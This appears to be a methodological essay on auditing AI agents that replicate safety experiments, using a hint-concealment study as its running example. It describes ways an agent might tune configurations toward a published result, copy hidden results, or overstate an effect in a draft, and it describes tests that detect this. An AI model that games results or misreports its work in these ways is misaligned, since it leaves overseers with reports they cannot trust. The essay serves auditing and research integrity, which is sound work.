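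Both groups must receive the same description of the method. Otherwise the full paper might help an honest agent find the right configuration, and the extra matches would look like tuning.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler and colleagues prepared blinded versions of 48 papers in economics and political science. They instructed a language model to describe each paper's data, variables and statistical models without revealing any results, including the direction of the effects. They also checked the descriptions of the tables for numerals. The agents received these descriptions, the original data and copies of the tables with the values blanked out.

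Kohler and colleagues hid the results because agents that could see them in early versions "would often copy them directly". They do not report how many times this happened, and the final study had no group with the full paper, so it does not measure how much difference hiding the results made.

Hiding the results also requires checking that agents don't find them. The original papers stayed on the same machine, outside the folder the agents had permission to use, so a program searched each run's record for forbidden files and web addresses, and a language model reviewed the record too. The researchers inspected serious suspected cases and reran any runs in which results had leaked. A separate check looked for statistics typed directly into the code and rated 42 of 335 runs as less than clean. Those runs had an average grade of 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for the clean ones. An agent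 that can't see the results can still make up a number, but can't easily match the published one.

Agents did well without seeing the published results. Over 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 of the original standard errors of the published value, although people had already reproduced every paper in the set. The main drawback of blinding is that the summary may leave out a detail that an honest agent needs. When Kohler and colleagues tried a less detailed summary on ten papers, grades fell by about a third of a step, which is within the normal variation between runs.

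*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents could see, but not in the way a hidden-target test requires. The preregistered study gave Claude Opus 4.7 one claim from each of 180 published studies, along with the data and either the full paper, the paper without its methods, or only the abstract. Claude analysed each claim five times under each condition. The researchers expressed effects as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, and compared the average of the five runs with the published effect.

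| What the agent could see | Studies within 0.05 of the published effect | Studies within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without its methods | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. No group had the methods without the results, so we can't isolate the effect of seeing the target. But an agent that saw the results without the methods was free to pick any analysis that gave the published effect, and it hardly matched more often than an agent with only the abstract. This is some evidence against strong tuning, at least when the prompt tells the agent to commit to one analysis and not to copy the paper's statistics. The evidence is weaker because some abstracts state the result, so some agents with only the abstract saw the target too.

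Encouragement made little difference either. When the agent was prompted to work as a supportive analyst who expected the claim to hold up, 24% of the effects were within 0.05 of the published ones, compared with 28% under a sceptical prompt. Unlike the message in SocSci-Repro-Bench, neither prompt included a request to choose among results.

Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of these studies, and the agents produced a usable effect size for 82 of them. Across those 82, the agents' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have stayed closer to each paper's analysis. The agents could have done this by following the paper's method or by aiming at its result. A comparison with the unaltered published numbers cannot distinguish the two, because an honest agent's results also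 correlate with the published effects.

### Showing agents a false target

An altered target breaks this link. The auditor prepares two copies of the paper that differ only in the published result. In the hint experiment, one gives a concealment rate of 30% and the other 40%. The auditor assigns runs to the copies at random and calculates

slope = (average result of runs shown 40% − average result of runs shown 30%) / 10.

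The model conceals hints equally often whichever copy the agent reads, so an honest agent's slope is 0, apart from chance. An agent that always reaches its target has a slope of 1. If the two groups average 27% and 22%, the slope is 0.5, meaning the agent's result moves half a point for every point of change in the target. The anchoring index in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is based on a similar idea, but it applies to a model's estimates, not its measurements.

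The number of runs the auditor needs depends on how much results vary between runs of the same kind. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where *n* is the number of runs per group, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With a standard deviation of 6 points and a slope of 0.5, the difference is 5 points, and the auditor needs about 23 runs per group.

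| Change to this example | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| All runs use the same 200 stored answers | 18 |
| The targets are 30% and 50% | 6 |
| The slope is 0.2 | 142 |
| Half the runs tune all the way and half don't tune | 52 |

Sharing stored answers helps because it removes the sampling error. In the last row the slope is still 0.5, but the results within each group are more spread out, so the auditor should plot the individual results as well as calculate the slope. Two clusters, one near the true rate and one near the target, suggest that the agent tuned in some runs and not in others, while a shift in the whole group suggests that the target slightly influenced every run.

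An estimated slope of 0 from 23 runs per group doesn't rule out tuning, because the 95% confidence interval extends from about -0.35 to 0.35. The slope can also miss tuning if the targets are out of reach. Suppose the true rate is 20% and no defensible configuration gives more than 31%. An agent that tunes every run would report about 30% in one group and 31% in the other, for a slope of only 0.1. A third group with no visible target would average about 20%, which would reveal the tuning. Setting one target above the third group's rate and one below it also helps.

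### An agent that knows or suspects the true result

If the agent remembers the real 30% from training and aims for it in both groups, its slope will be 0. Holtdirk and colleagues tested for such memory by giving Claude Opus 4.7 each paper's reference and claim, without the data. It reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce five papers from before the models' training cutoff and five from after it, and found no significant difference in grades between the two sets of papers.

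Both tests used social science, and a model may remember a much-discussed safety paper better than a social science paper. An auditor can avoid this problem by altering a paper published after the model's training ended, or by writing up an unpublished experiment.

The agent may also notice the alteration. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) studied AI reviewers and writers, not replications, by planting wrong numbers that contradicted the rest of the paper in recent machine learning papers. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, the reviewing models quoted planted values in more than nine out of ten reviews, although they lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. A replicating agent reads the numbers closely, so it would probably notice such contradictions too.

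The false paper must therefore be consistent throughout. An auditor who changes 30% to 40% also has to change the number of concealing answers from 60 out of 200 to 80. If the paper reports that the model took the hint 120 times, the concealment rate among those answers has to rise from 50% to 67%. The abstract, the figures and any results files shipped with the code must match the new numbers.

An agent that still becomes suspicious may take more care than usual, which would make its slope misleadingly low. The auditor can search the records for signs of suspicion, but should keep the runs that show them in the main comparison. If 40% looks less believable than 30%, excluding those runs would remove more from the 40% group, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The auditor should label every report from the experiment so that nobody later cites a replication of a false number.

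A more difficult objection is that an agent may have a good reason to use the target. One paper in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* did not explain how its data coded party affiliation. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrat, and another correctly assumed that 200 did. A published coefficient would have helped them decide. An agent that uses the target this way and discloses it is doing open calibration, but its slope is still positive. The slope shows only that results depend on the target, so the auditor must still read the reports to see which agents disclosed this. A better approach is to give the agent another way to settle the question, such as a codebook for the data or some of the original judge's scores. An agent that ignores these and follows the target has a much weaker justification.

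A positive slope does not require a deliberate search either. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that six language models generally gave higher numerical estimates when the prompt contained a higher number. The median shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people. The models were answering estimation questions rather than running experiments, but an agent makes similar judgements when it decides where to set a threshold, and the published number may influence those judgements in the same way.

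### Rerunning the final configuration

An auditor who has only one finished replication can freeze its final code, model version, prompt, judge and threshold, then collect new answers with new seeds. The agent takes no part in the rerun, so it cannot select among the new results.

Suppose the published rate is 30% and the true rate is 20%, but the agent tried seeds until one gave 28%. A rerun with 200 new answers will fall back towards 20%, and it will come within 3 points of the published rate only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, the rerun will come that close about two thirds of the time. With 800 new answers, the chance of a match is practically zero if the true rate is 20% and about 94% if it is 30%. One rerun therefore recovers most of the evidence that a search over seeds destroys, even if nobody knows how many seeds the agent tried.

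The new seeds are essential. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research projects by agents, none of them a safety replication. A reviewer reran every first draft and got the reported numbers each time. In one project, the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. But the project's own control tests, which included other random seeds, had produced changes as large as the effect the draft claimed. The agent had written a rule for qualifying the effect before seeing the results. The draft's abstract presented the effect without applying that rule. After the review, the agent conceded that it had not established the effect. Rerunning the stored code could not have exposed the problem, because it would have repeated the same choices with the same seed.

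Rerunning the final setup with new seeds does not reveal whether the agent chose its threshold, judge or prompt to match the published result. If the agent raised the rate from 20% to 31% by lowering the threshold from 7 to 6, new answers scored with the threshold at 6 will again give about 31%. These reruns will match the published rate about as often as a correct replication would.

| What the agent selected | Result with new seeds | What the auditor should change |
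|---|---|---|
| Seed | Falls back towards 20% | Nothing else |
| Threshold | Stays near 31% | Count the same scores at neighbouring thresholds |
| Judge | Stays near 31% | Score the same answers with a second judge |
| Prompt | Stays near 31% | Collect answers to newly written prompts |

### Changing one choice at a time

The auditor should change these settings separately, because changing the judge and the prompt together would not show which one mattered. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit this. For each analytical choice, one language model records the original setting and another proposes a defensible alternative, adding a second only if it is materially different. A separate model then reviews whether each alternative is scientifically justified before any agent runs it. The review needs to come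 first because an auditor who tries many alternatives and reports the most damaging one is also selecting by result.

Trying neighbouring thresholds is the easiest check, since the scores already exist. If thresholds of 5, 6, 7 and 8 give 35%, 31%, 20% and 16%, the match is fragile because it depends heavily on whether answers that score exactly 6 count as concealment. That does not prove the agent tuned the threshold, since an honest agent might also have chosen 6, and the original researchers might have used it. But it gives the auditor a reason to ask how the agent chose 6.

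If a second judge disagrees with the first, someone has to check which is right. Suppose the first judge flags 62 of 200 answers, the second flags 40, and 38 answers are flagged by both. They disagree on only 26 answers, so a person who hasn't seen either verdict can read all of them. If that person usually agrees with the second judge, the first flagged too many. The person should also read a random sample of the other answers, because both judges may have made the same mistake.

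Prompts can be varied much like seeds. Someone who has not seen the results writes ten new versions of the prompt that fit the paper's description. Suppose suitable wordings give an average rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings. An agent that tried enough wordings could find one that gives 30%, but with 200 answers per wording, the average for the ten new ones would usually be within 4 points of 20%. If the paper printed its exact prompt and the agent used it, a drop under new wordings reflects a limitation of the original finding and is not evidence against the agent.

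### Claims with a known negative answer

An auditor can also give the agent published claims that human teams have already failed to replicate, such as 19 of the 39 claims in ReplicatorBench. The agent reads the original paper, including its positive result, so an agent biased towards that result should wrongly report success on many of these claims.

Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human teams on 76.9% of the 39 claims, o3 on 66.7%, GPT-4o on 61.5% and GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. These scores do not distinguish a bias towards the paper from ordinary mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues don't break the errors down by type. GPT-5's published averages for precision and recall imply that seven of its nine errors were in the same direction, but not which direction. Mostly false successes would mean that GPT-5 favoured the papers, while mostly false failures could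 mean that it simply struggled to get the analyses right.

An agent can also pass a negative control because its code is broken. In one ReplicatorBench run, the agent translated an analysis into another programming language and loaded the file "data_clean.rds" instead of "data_clean_5pct.rds". Both files existed, so the code ran without an error and led to the wrong conclusion. An agent that makes many such mistakes will often report that a claim failed, so it will appear independent of the published result when tested on claims that really are false. The auditor therefore needs to test claims that hold up as well as claims that don't, and should report the error rate for each group separately.

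Negative controls are more informative when the auditor combines them with a hidden target. Suppose an agent wrongly declares success on 10% of false claims when it can't see the published results. If seeing the results had no effect, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of making six or more such errors on 19 false claims.

ReplicatorBench covers social and behavioural science, and its answer key depends on human replications that could be wrong. For a safety experiment, the auditor can construct a case with a more certain answer. People read 200 stored answers and confirm that none conceals a hint. The agent receives these answers with a paper that reports a concealment rate of 30%. The auditor measures beforehand how often several reasonable judges flag these answers by mistake. If they flag between 2% and 6% and the agent reports 29%, the auditor knows that the difference came from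 the agent's choices or errors, and can look for the cause in the record.

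## Preregistering and auditing an agent-run safety replication

An auditor who reruns an agent's final configuration still has to work out why the agent chose it. Preregistration makes this easier because the agent or its user records and dates the configuration and decision rule before anyone knows the result. If an agent registers a judge threshold of 7 for the invented hint experiment and then reports a rate at 6, anyone comparing the plan with the report will see the change.

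A preregistered plan restricts only what an agent does after it is registered, so an agent that has already tried four thresholds can register the one that worked. A vague plan restricts little, since an agent that registers "a suitable threshold" can still use any of them, and even a precise plan helps only if someone reads it.

### How preregistration has worked for people

Psychologists began preregistering their studies in large numbers in the 2010s, and many did not follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from one leading journal against their plans. Two studies had no deviations, and one disclosed all of its deviations. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the researchers did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Claesen and colleagues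 left out another 11 plans because they could not identify the final version or the plan lacked basic details.

These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, but later ones had similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and again found frequent undisclosed deviations and missing details. Researchers who used a more comprehensive template generally wrote more usable plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a paper on sports science, cites an examination of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% omitted a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one.

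Few reviewers or editors check preregistrations. The same paper cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with open peer review, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration.

It is unclear how much preregistration has reduced p-hacking. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. If preregistration prevented p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects, but neither difference appeared. The preregistered studies also had larger samples (960 participants on average, compared with 537), which would tend to produce more significant results and could have hidden some of the benefit. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to preregister, so the comparison can't establish whether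 preregistration reduces p-hacking.

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes it cheaper to check a paper against its plan. It finds the matching passages in the two documents and uses a language model to flag possible deviations, for about 40 cents a report. A person makes the final judgement, and the researchers have not yet finished a formal evaluation. Keeping a person in charge seems wise for now. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of assessing reproducibility in social science and found that, as their title states, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*.

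An agent-run replication has an advantage over a psychology study because the agent can register its configuration as a file, and a program that the agent cannot alter can run exactly that file. Nobody then has to compare two documents to find out whether the threshold changed.

### What to fix before an experiment on a language model

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which contains the anchoring demonstration, proposes a template for experiments in which language models are the subjects. Researchers would record:

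- the exact version of the model and the date of access
- the full text of every prompt
- the temperature, the seeds and the limits on length and retries
- the judge's version and instructions, and what happens when it refuses or when judges disagree
- the rules for excluding malformed or refused answers
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule

Researchers would also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Trying fifteen prompts may not be wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt could be the one that gave the expected result. If researchers plan to test robustness across several models, they must list all the models in advance and report all the results.

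Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". The paper replies that cheap experiments make an undisclosed search easier, so a plan is needed more. Another objection is that researchers could release their code instead, but released code seldom includes the prompts and models they tried and dropped.

The template offers less protection against someone who runs the experiment before registering it. Researchers are asked to attest that they have not yet collected data, but the paper acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. The paper also doesn't test whether the template changes what researchers report.

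In addition to the template's fields, the plan for a replication should state the target and the tolerance, list every setting that the original paper leaves out, and record who has seen the published result.

Researchers have already preregistered work of this kind. One example, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, tests how well coding agents reproduce published numbers, with 140 runs on 35 tasks from 16 psychology papers.

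### Registering before the model exists

Nobody can secretly run an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) build on this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. Register it, along with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model.
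4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can include a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a check on a field-specific task.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers presumed that people had written all the reviews, because they predate public chatbots. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

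They tried 11 configurations, some with slanted instructions, on models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether each successful configuration also succeeded on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the reviews and in 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries.

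They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

On the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% line, a base rate of 24%. A configuration that had just succeeded crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. That helps the protocol, because a researcher would gain little by searching. But it also suggests that many of these hacks were noise, since with 100 pairs a shift of 3 points is only three answers. On the reviews, successful configurations succeeded again on the next model 26% of the time, compared with a base rate of 12%, so some of those hacks probably had a lasting cause. Thomas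 and colleagues report that the protocol also worked well with stricter definitions of a hack, although few configurations moved the results that far.

The protocol still blocked many hacks under less favourable conditions. It blocked at least 60% when the researcher registered the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or most often on past models, and at least 50% when only one company's models were eligible, though some of these groups were very small. The protocol also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did.

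The main drawback is the wait, a median of 10.3 days. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

Neither task was a replication or a safety experiment, and a replication can't always use the protocol unchanged. If a paper claims that a particular model conceals hints, testing a newer model changes what is being studied. The judge is easier to replace. An agent could register that the judge will be the first eligible model released after a certain date, which would prevent it from choosing a judge for its leniency. The new judge might still be lenient or strict by chance, so the eligibility rule should require it to agree with some of the original judge's verdicts.

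### When the paper leaves settings out

A replicator can't preregister settings that nobody has written down. If the paper omits the threshold and the code needs debugging, a plan written at the start will soon be wrong, and the agent will have to deviate from it.

The agent can first explore on prompts that it will not use for the final result. The auditor divides the prompts into an exploration set and a reserved set that the agent cannot access. The agent may debug its code and settle the missing settings on the exploration set, up to a fixed number of logged attempts. It then freezes the configuration, and a program runs it once on the reserved prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows staged plans like this one, in which early data may change the design if the researchers have written the rule for the change beforehand.

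Reserved prompts have the same advantage as an unreleased model, because the agent can't have seen results on them before it registered its plan. Like new seeds, though, they don't correct for a judge or threshold that the agent chose to fit the target.

The agent should therefore explore without seeing the published concealment rate or its own. It can use the paper's other figures to check its work. The limit on attempts is still useful, because an agent might remember the published rate from training and estimate its own rate by reading the answers.

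If an agent finds a serious bug after the final run, it should report the registered result, correct the code, run it on a spare set of prompts and report the new result as well.

### A plan for the hint experiment

As before, the paper behind the hint experiment reports that the model took the hint in 120 of 200 answers and concealed it in 60 (30% of all answers). Suppose the paper also names the model and the judge and prints the judge's instructions, but doesn't state the threshold. Its appendix prints 40 of the answers with their original verdicts, 20 "concealing" and 20 "not concealing". Because the split is even, the appendix doesn't reveal the concealment rate.

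The auditor, a person who does not work for the user, holds the target. The agent receives the paper's method, the rate at which the model took the hint and the 40 printed answers. The auditor takes 1,000 new questions from the public collection that the paper used and registers this plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model under study | The exact version in the paper, at the provider's default temperature |
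| Prompts | The wording printed in the paper |
| Questions | 200 for exploration and 800 in reserve |
| Judge | The version and instructions in the paper |
| Threshold | The one that agrees with the most printed verdicts |
| Exclusions | Retry an unreadable verdict once, then drop the answer and report how many were dropped |
| Main result | Concealing answers as a share of all answers |
| Exploration | At most six attempts, with the concealment rate hidden |
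| Decision rule | Within 3 points of the target is a match, and more than 7 points away is a difference |
| Second judge | The first eligible model released after registration that agrees with at least 34 of the 40 printed verdicts |
| Other thresholds | Report 5, 6, 7 and 8 |

The 7 points come from the sampling error in both studies. With 200 original answers and 800 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, and 1.96 times that is about 7.

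If both studies measure the same true rate, this rule gives a match about 59% of the time, a difference 5% of the time and neither 35% of the time. The last figure is high because the original study was small. Even a very large replication would fall within 3 points of the published rate only about 65% of the time.

### From the attempt log to a verdict

The agent uses four of its six attempts:

| Attempt | What the agent did | What it saw |
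|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the 200 exploration questions | The program crashed after 140 answers |
| 2 | Fixed the crash and ran them again | The model took the hint in 70 answers (35%) |
| 3 | Fixed a bug that left the hint out of some prompts | The model took the hint in 118 answers (59%) |
| 4 | Scored the 40 printed answers at four thresholds | Agreement on 31 answers at 5, 33 at 6, 37 at 7 and 34 at 8 |

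The agent freezes the configuration with a threshold of 7, and the auditor's program runs it once on the 800 reserved questions. The model takes the hint in 472 answers (59%), close to the paper's 60%. The judge finds concealment in 168 of the 800 answers (21%). This is 9 points below the published 30%, so under the decision rule the result differs from the paper's.

The auditor then runs the registered checks. The second judge flags 156 answers (19.5%), 144 of which the first judge had also flagged. Together the two judges flagged 180 different answers. Even if all 180 involve concealment, the rate is only 22.5%, which is 7.5 points below 30%. The auditor reads a random sample of the other 620 answers in case both judges missed the same kind of concealment.

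The results at other thresholds are less reassuring. A threshold of 5 would give 35.5%, 6 would give 31.5% and 8 would give 16%, so an agent that picked 6 would have matched the paper. But the printed verdicts support a threshold of 7. Six of the 40 printed answers score exactly 6, and the original judge called five of them "not concealing". Six answers are limited evidence, so the auditor should report the 31.5% beside the verdict, not in an appendix.

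The auditor chooses from four verdicts, each with a fixed wording:

| Verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Matched | "The registered configuration, run once on reserved prompts, came within the tolerance, and the registered checks did not change this." |
| Differed | "The registered configuration, run once on reserved prompts, differed from the published result by more than sampling error would explain." |
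| Undetermined | "The result was too imprecise to decide, or it depends on a setting that the paper does not state." |
| Matched only after search | "Of *n* completed configurations, *k* came within the tolerance. The agent chose the reported one after seeing results." |

Here the verdict is "differed", but the same 800 answers could have led to two other verdicts. If the paper had printed no verdicts, there would have been no reason to prefer a threshold of 7 over 6, and the verdict would have been "undetermined". If an agent working without a plan had measured 21% at a threshold of 7, then switched to 6 and reported 31.5%, the verdict would have been "matched only after search", with one match in two configurations.

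A replication can be marked "differed" even if the original researchers made no mistake. For example, the provider may have changed the model without renaming it, or the new questions may be easier.

### Testing the agent on a sample of papers

Hiding the target works only if nobody leaks it and the agent doesn't remember it. The auditor can measure how much the agent's result depends on knowing the target by showing it altered targets. Suppose the user has commissioned 20 replications. Testing them all this way would be expensive, so the auditor picks two at random, and this one is among them.

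For each experiment, the auditor restarts the agent 12 times with the full paper, giving the published rate as 30% in six runs and 50% in the other six. The agent chooses the judge's instructions and the threshold, and works from stored exploration answers. In the hint experiment, the agent reports an average of 21.5% when shown 30%, and 22.5% when shown 50%. The reported rate therefore rises by 0.05 points for each point added to the published rate, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.4 if results vary between runs by about 5 points. The agent probably doesn't move its result even halfway towards a target it can see, but it may move it by a smaller amount.

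The whole audit of the hint experiment takes more computing than a simple replication:

| | Simple replication | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 | 2.2 |
| Answers from the model under study | 200 | 1,340 |
| Judgements | 200 | About 1,900 |

The 2.2 agent runs are the replication itself plus 1.2 altered-target runs, which is one paper's share of 24 runs split among 20 papers. Most of the extra answers and judgements come from the larger sample and the second judge, which also make the result more precise. The table leaves out the auditor's time, which may well cost more than the computing. A user who can't afford the full audit could drop the altered-target runs and keep the hidden target, the log and the reserved prompts.

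### Paying for correct verdicts

An agent has less reason to tune its results if it isn't rewarded for claiming a match. Benchmark designers can do this by including claims known to be false and rewarding the correct verdict.

Suppose 30% of the claims are known failures, and the agent earns 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 2 for each false match. An agent that always claims a match earns 1 point on 70% of the claims and loses 2 on the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points per claim. If the benchmark gave 1 point for every claimed match, the same agent would average 1.

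The table compares it with an agent that always claims a difference and with a careful agent that reaches the correct verdict on 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims.

| Policy | 1 point per match | 1 per correct verdict, −2 per false match | The same, and −2 per false difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claim a match | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always claim a difference | 0 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
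| Be right 90% of the time | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Under the first scheme, the careful agent does worse than the one that always claims a match. The second scheme corrects this, but it lets an agent that rejects every paper earn three times as much as one that accepts every paper. Penalising false claims of a difference as well removes that advantage.

If "undetermined" earns 0, the last scheme also encourages caution. An agent gets the highest expected score by claiming a match only when it is more than two thirds sure that the finding holds, and a difference only when it is more than two thirds sure that the finding doesn't hold.

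An agent that always claims a match averages 1 − 3*f* points, where *f* is the share of false claims. This average reaches zero when a third of the claims are false. If only 5% are false, the average is 0.85, and an agent can do well without running anything. A benchmark with few failures therefore needs a larger penalty.

The failed claims also have to look like the others, or the agent will learn to recognise them. ReplicatorBench has 19 failed claims from social science. For safety experiments, the auditor would have to construct most of the failed claims, for example by changing the published rate in a paper whose true result is well established.

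An agent can also reach the correct verdict by guessing, so the scorer should award the point only if the log contains the registered run and the report discloses every completed attempt.

### Tuning towards a failed replication

Rewarding refutations more than confirmations would cause the opposite problem, which Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) call "null hacking" in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They argue that people who replicate famous studies get more attention when the finding fails, which gives them a reason to choose analyses that make it fail.

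Their example is one of Bryan's own findings. In 2011, he and his colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote if a survey had asked them about "being a voter" instead of about "voting". Another team found no effect in a sample more than 14 times as large, but it ran the experiment mostly during uncompetitive primary elections. The team repeated the experiment in more prominent elections and again reported no effect.

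Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second attempt with 270 models they considered reasonable, and the effect was statistically significant in 137 of them. When they shuffled the data so that no real effect could exist, they got that many significant results only 3.1% of the time. The other team's models included 95 control variables, many of them closely correlated, and gave much lower estimates than any others.

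The case shows that a replicator's choices can hide an effect, but not that they did so here. Bryan and colleagues were defending their own finding and decided which models were reasonable. They also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Their simplest model had a one-tailed p-value of 0.036, which would be about 0.07 in the more usual two-tailed test. Replication Index's *Christopher J Bryan claims replicators p hack to get non significant results* (2019) argues that the original voting results look selected. In a 2025 review of Bryan and colleagues' paper, Replication Index adds that tests have often found selection for significant results in original studies, but not yet for non-significant results in replications.

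Agents could easily null-hack, because there are more ways to miss a published result than to match it. Suppose the true concealment rate is 30%, as published, and results vary across defensible configurations with a standard deviation of 6 points. One configuration chosen without regard to the result will be more than 7 points off about 24% of the time. An agent that tries five and reports the result farthest from 30% will miss by that much 75% of the time. An agent could also appear to refute the paper by leaving a bug in place. In the ICML challenge, which rewarded a falsification as much as a reproduction, reviewers later disproved some of the falsifications.

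Preregistration doesn't fully prevent this either. Bryan and colleagues point out that a replicator can register choices that look rigorous but make an effect harder to find. In the hint experiment, an agent could register an unusually strict judge and describe it as a precaution against false positives.

Having both sides agree to the plan first would help. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* recommends this for tests of a theory. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. Supporters and opponents of the theory can then settle the method before either knows the outcome, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss the result.

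For the hint experiment, the auditor could send the plan to the original researchers and to someone who doubts their finding, and give them two weeks to reply. The auditor would pass on comments about the method but remove anything that reveals the target. The original researchers might reply that they used a threshold of 6. The agent would then register 6 before anyone knew that it gives 31.5% and that 7 gives 21%, and the replication would match the published result.
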